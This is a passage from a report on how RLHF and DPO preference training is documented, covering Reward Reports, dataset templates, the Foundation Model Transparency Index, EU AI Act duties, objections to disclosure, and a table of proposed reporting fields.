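$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}}\big)$$

which has the two scores the wrong way round. With the preferred answer two points ahead, the usual loss is 0.13 and this one is 2.13. Anyone who trained on the printed formula would teach the reward model to prefer the rejected answers. It is surely a slip, since a working program would have exposed it at once, but a reader who had only the equation would have to notice the error unaided.

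Lambert and colleagues also called for tests that compare reward models by category, such as reasoning and factual accuracy. A team led by Lambert released such a test, RewardBench, the following year, and other groups have since used it and its successor widely. The proposed questions about annotators have not been adopted as widely. On the treatment of human data more generally, Lambert and colleagues cite research that found "mixed uptake" of the guidance that research venues give to scientists.

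### Reward Reports and templates for data

In 2022, Gilbert, Lambert, Zick and two co-authors proposed Reward Reports, in which developers record what a system optimises, why they chose that goal and how the system behaves after release. Developers add a new entry whenever any of this changes.

Such a record would be useful for iterated RLHF, because a description written at the end is likely to cover only the final reward model. It could omit the policy each round started from, which mattered a great deal in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

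Adoption of Reward Reports seems to have been slight, and no widely used language model appears to come with one. Both 2023 papers recommend them, but Gilbert contributed to all three publications, so these recommendations are not evidence of independent uptake.

Documentation templates for datasets are older and more general. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) lists questions about why and how a team created a dataset, what it contains and which uses are suitable. *Data statements*, proposed the same year for language data, include annotators' demographics. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) covers annotation itself, including how a team words the task, selects annotators and handles disagreements between them.

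These templates would fill many of the gaps in annotator documentation that Kirk and colleagues found, but that survey is too old to show whether the templates have since changed practice. Datasheets also leave a gap in reporting on preference training, because dataset creators can't know what later users will do with the data. Even if UltraFeedback's creators documented GPT-4's ratings in full, readers would still depend on Zephyr's developers to learn that they had picked the rejected answer at random.

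### No agreed standard for RLHF or DPO

As of October 2026, no conference, standards body or group of laboratories appears to have issued reporting rules specifically for RLHF or DPO. Individual companies or research groups may have their own rules, but none is well enough known for papers to cite as a shared standard.

*Natural Language Processing* (Arabov, 2026), a textbook with a chapter on preference training, requires students to report the model's exact revision, library versions, hardware, seeds, decoding options and important optimisation settings. Students must also compare methods on the same test material and with the same budget, and avoid tuning repeatedly on the test set. The equal-budget rule addresses a weakness in many DPO comparisons, where only the new method gets a proper search for settings. But these are one author's rules for coursework, and they don't cover details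 specific to preference training, such as whether a loss sums or averages log-probabilities.

### What companies disclose

Companies usually describe a new model in a system card or model card, a document that reports its evaluations and safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check on whether these documents also explain training. It scored 13 companies' flagship models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents.

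Thirty-four of the indicators concern the resources and methods used to build the model. Several apply directly to preference training:

- the main sources of new human data, the instructions given to the people who produced it, and their pay, location and protections
- the main sources and purposes of synthetic data, meaning data that models generated
- every stage of training, with its objective
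- code that would let others train the model
- a description of the data detailed enough for others to replicate it

The companies satisfied 9.2 of the 34 on average, with a median of six. Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic satisfied at most three each. Nine of the 13 companies named their computing supplier, the only one of the 34 that a large majority satisfied. By contrast, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT gave the number of contractors, their selection test, their rate of agreement and the number of prompts at each stage.

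Wan and colleagues found that companies were much more willing to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks. These evaluations correspond to the later items on Casper and colleagues' list, while the items on human feedback remain the least documented. Even the published evaluations often lacked the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them.

These results describe models that companies offered in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so documentation for later models may contain more or less detail. The index also has no indicators for β, the learning rate, seeds or the number of settings tried. IBM scored 95 out of 100 and satisfied all 34 indicators on building the model, but that does not guarantee that another team could repeat IBM's preference training.

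The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. It is hard to tell how much of that drop reflects less disclosure, just as it is hard to interpret a change in win rate when the judge is new. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged, and they made several stricter. The group of companies changed too. According to the index team's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

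Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in transparency, but its evidence seems to be the same index, judging by Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Help Net Security also reports a separate finding from the AI Index, that most models are released without their training code.

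Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, doesn't solve this. Alibaba and DeepSeek offer open weights but scored 26 and 32. In an August 2026 analysis, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The sample apparently excludes the most open projects, since Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are also exceptions. Researchers can download many strong open models and run DPO on them, but for most of these models they can't find out what preference training the developers have already done.

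### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, one of two separate duties that have applied to new models since August 2025. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the code includes a form for this documentation. The form covers the stages and methods of training, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise, and how the company obtained and selected its data.

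This would include a preference-training stage, but only in general terms. A company could probably write "DPO on human and synthetic preference pairs" and explain that choice without giving β or the number of settings it tried. The public doesn't receive the completed form. The EU's AI Office can request it, national authorities can obtain it through that office, and companies that build products on the model get less of the information. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

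The other duty is to publish a summary of the training data, following a template from the European Commission. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed the five summaries found by March 2026. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, but Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

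The four passes are weak evidence of how companies in general would perform, because the sample contains only developers who chose to publish. Blankvoort and colleagues also devised the grading framework themselves. The missing summaries are easier to establish, but the Commission was not due to gain the power to impose fines until August 2026, so in March a company risked little by delaying publication.

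Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code of practice scored slightly higher than those that had not. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models rather than how the companies built them. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

### Objections to disclosure

Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason developers disclose so little. Preference data is expensive to collect, and a company that publishes its annotators' instructions lets competitors copy months of work. Blankvoort and colleagues describe developers becoming more secretive about training data as competition grew, to protect an advantage and avoid liability.

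IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business. Disclosing as much might still hurt OpenAI commercially, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value documentation more than consumers do. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. But one company refused to take part in the index, saying that such transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

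Commercial secrecy is also a much better reason to withhold preference data than to withhold experimental details. A rival could immediately use 100,000 preference pairs, but would gain very little from learning that a company ran each method with three seeds, tried nine settings for DPO and 27 for its own new loss, and used a particular version of GPT-4 as judge. Readers need these details to assess a claimed improvement.

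Casper and colleagues accept that publishing information critical to a model's capabilities might spread dangerous technology. But they argue that a company can usually describe its safety measures without giving instructions for building anything, and can otherwise show the details privately to auditors. Publishing ordinary DPO settings adds little risk, since complete recipes are already public.

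Disclosing only to auditors would also protect trade secrets, but it would serve only some of the purposes of disclosure. An auditor who reads the instructions and the reward model's test results can judge whether a company handled a risk responsibly. But other researchers still can't tell whether the company's new loss or better data improved the model. The auditor could partly solve this by running a controlled comparison on the company's data and publishing only the result. That would cost far more than reading documents, and outsiders would have to trust the auditor's choice of settings.

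Kirk and colleagues' proposal to publish a pseudonymous annotator ID with each judgement, along with a statement of annotators' backgrounds, poses a greater privacy risk when the group is small. If a company published the country, age band, gender and education of each of its 40 annotators, using five countries, four age bands, two genders and three levels of education, there would be 120 possible profiles. If each annotator were equally likely to have any of these profiles, about 29 of the 40 would have one that nobody else shared, and a colleague might recognise them. The company can reduce this risk by publishing separate totals for each characteristic and leaving demographic details off the IDs. Outsiders could still retrain without the most prolific annotators' judgements, but they could no longer test whether, for example, younger and older annotators preferred different answers.

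The work needed to follow a reporting rule depends on what the rule requires. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks, or up to six on request, to report on all 100 indicators, and one company declined because its team was too busy. A single paper has far less to report. Training programs already hold most of the settings and could save the values used, including defaults for settings the user left blank, as JudgeArena does for evaluations. Repeating runs and tuning a baseline's settings take much more time and computing, but a rule can require authors to state how many runs they did without requiring more runs.

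Another worry is that a standard written now would soon be out of date. A form designed for InstructGPT would have included fields for PPO and the value model, which DPO doesn't use, but none for the reference policy's role in the DPO loss. The transparency index supports this concern. Its designers changed 91 of its 100 indicators after two editions, so later results can't be cleanly compared with earlier ones.

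Reporting rules tied to the parts of a training recipe should last longer than rules tied to an algorithm, because every method of preference training has a starting model, data, an objective, settings and an evaluation, even if the settings change. The rules also have to be specific enough to produce useful answers. Under earlier editions of the index, a company could earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, and Wan and colleagues give "text generation" as an example of one too broad to be useful. A rule such as "Describe the training objective" could fail in the same way if authors answer only "DPO".

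### Reporting fields for preference training

The table below was compiled for this report, and no conference or regulator has adopted it. The middle column lists the checklists and proposals that cover at least part of each field. The general checklists cover settings and repeated runs best, while the RLHF proposals cover annotators and reward models. None of them specifically covers whether the loss sums or averages log-probabilities, where the KL penalty is applied, or which opponent and tie rule were used to calculate a win rate.

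| Field | Who asks for it, at least in part | Error that its absence can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, its exact revision, and the reference policy | Arabov; Wan and colleagues | Crediting the loss with a gain from a better SFT model |
| Source, version, number and filtering of preference pairs | Casper and colleagues; Wan and colleagues; Arabov; *Datasheets for Datasets* | Treating two different versions of a dataset as the same |
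| Annotators' selection, instructions, pay and background | Casper and colleagues; Lambert and colleagues; Wan and colleagues; NeurIPS; ACL | Mistaking a company's policy, or a few people's taste, for public opinion |
| Whether people or models chose the answers | Wan and colleagues, who score human and synthetic data separately | Presenting a model's choices as human preferences |
| Agreement among annotators and treatment of disagreement | Casper and colleagues; Lambert and colleagues; *CrowdWorkSheets* | Discarding a consistent minority view as noise |
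| Tests of the reward model | Casper and colleagues; Lambert and colleagues | Rewarding answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes |
| Exact loss, including sums or averages, added terms, and the form and position of any KL penalty | Casper and colleagues, for the reward model; Wan and colleagues, in general terms | Comparing β values that mean different things, or models trained towards different optima |
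| β, learning rate and schedule, batch size, number of updates | NeurIPS; ACL; Arabov | Using a baseline with settings that don't suit the model or data |
| Range and number of settings tried for each method, and the rule for choosing among them | NeurIPS; ACL; Arabov | Mistaking extra tuning for a better method |
| Code, configuration files and library versions | NeurIPS; ACL; Wan and colleagues; Arabov | Overlooking changed defaults, or code that differs from the printed equation |
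| Number of training runs, the seeds and what they control, and the type of spread reported | NeurIPS; ACL; Arabov | Reporting a lucky run, or counting identical runs as independent |
| Learning curves for reward, KL divergence and quality | Lambert and colleagues | Missing over-optimisation, or a stopping point that favours one method |
| Test prompts, decoding settings, judge's version and instructions, opponent, answer order, tie rule and length correction | Wan and colleagues, for evaluation code and prompts; Arabov, for decoding and sample size | Comparing win rates that measure different things |
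| Failed runs and rejected datasets | Arabov, in general terms | Making a fragile recipe look reliable |
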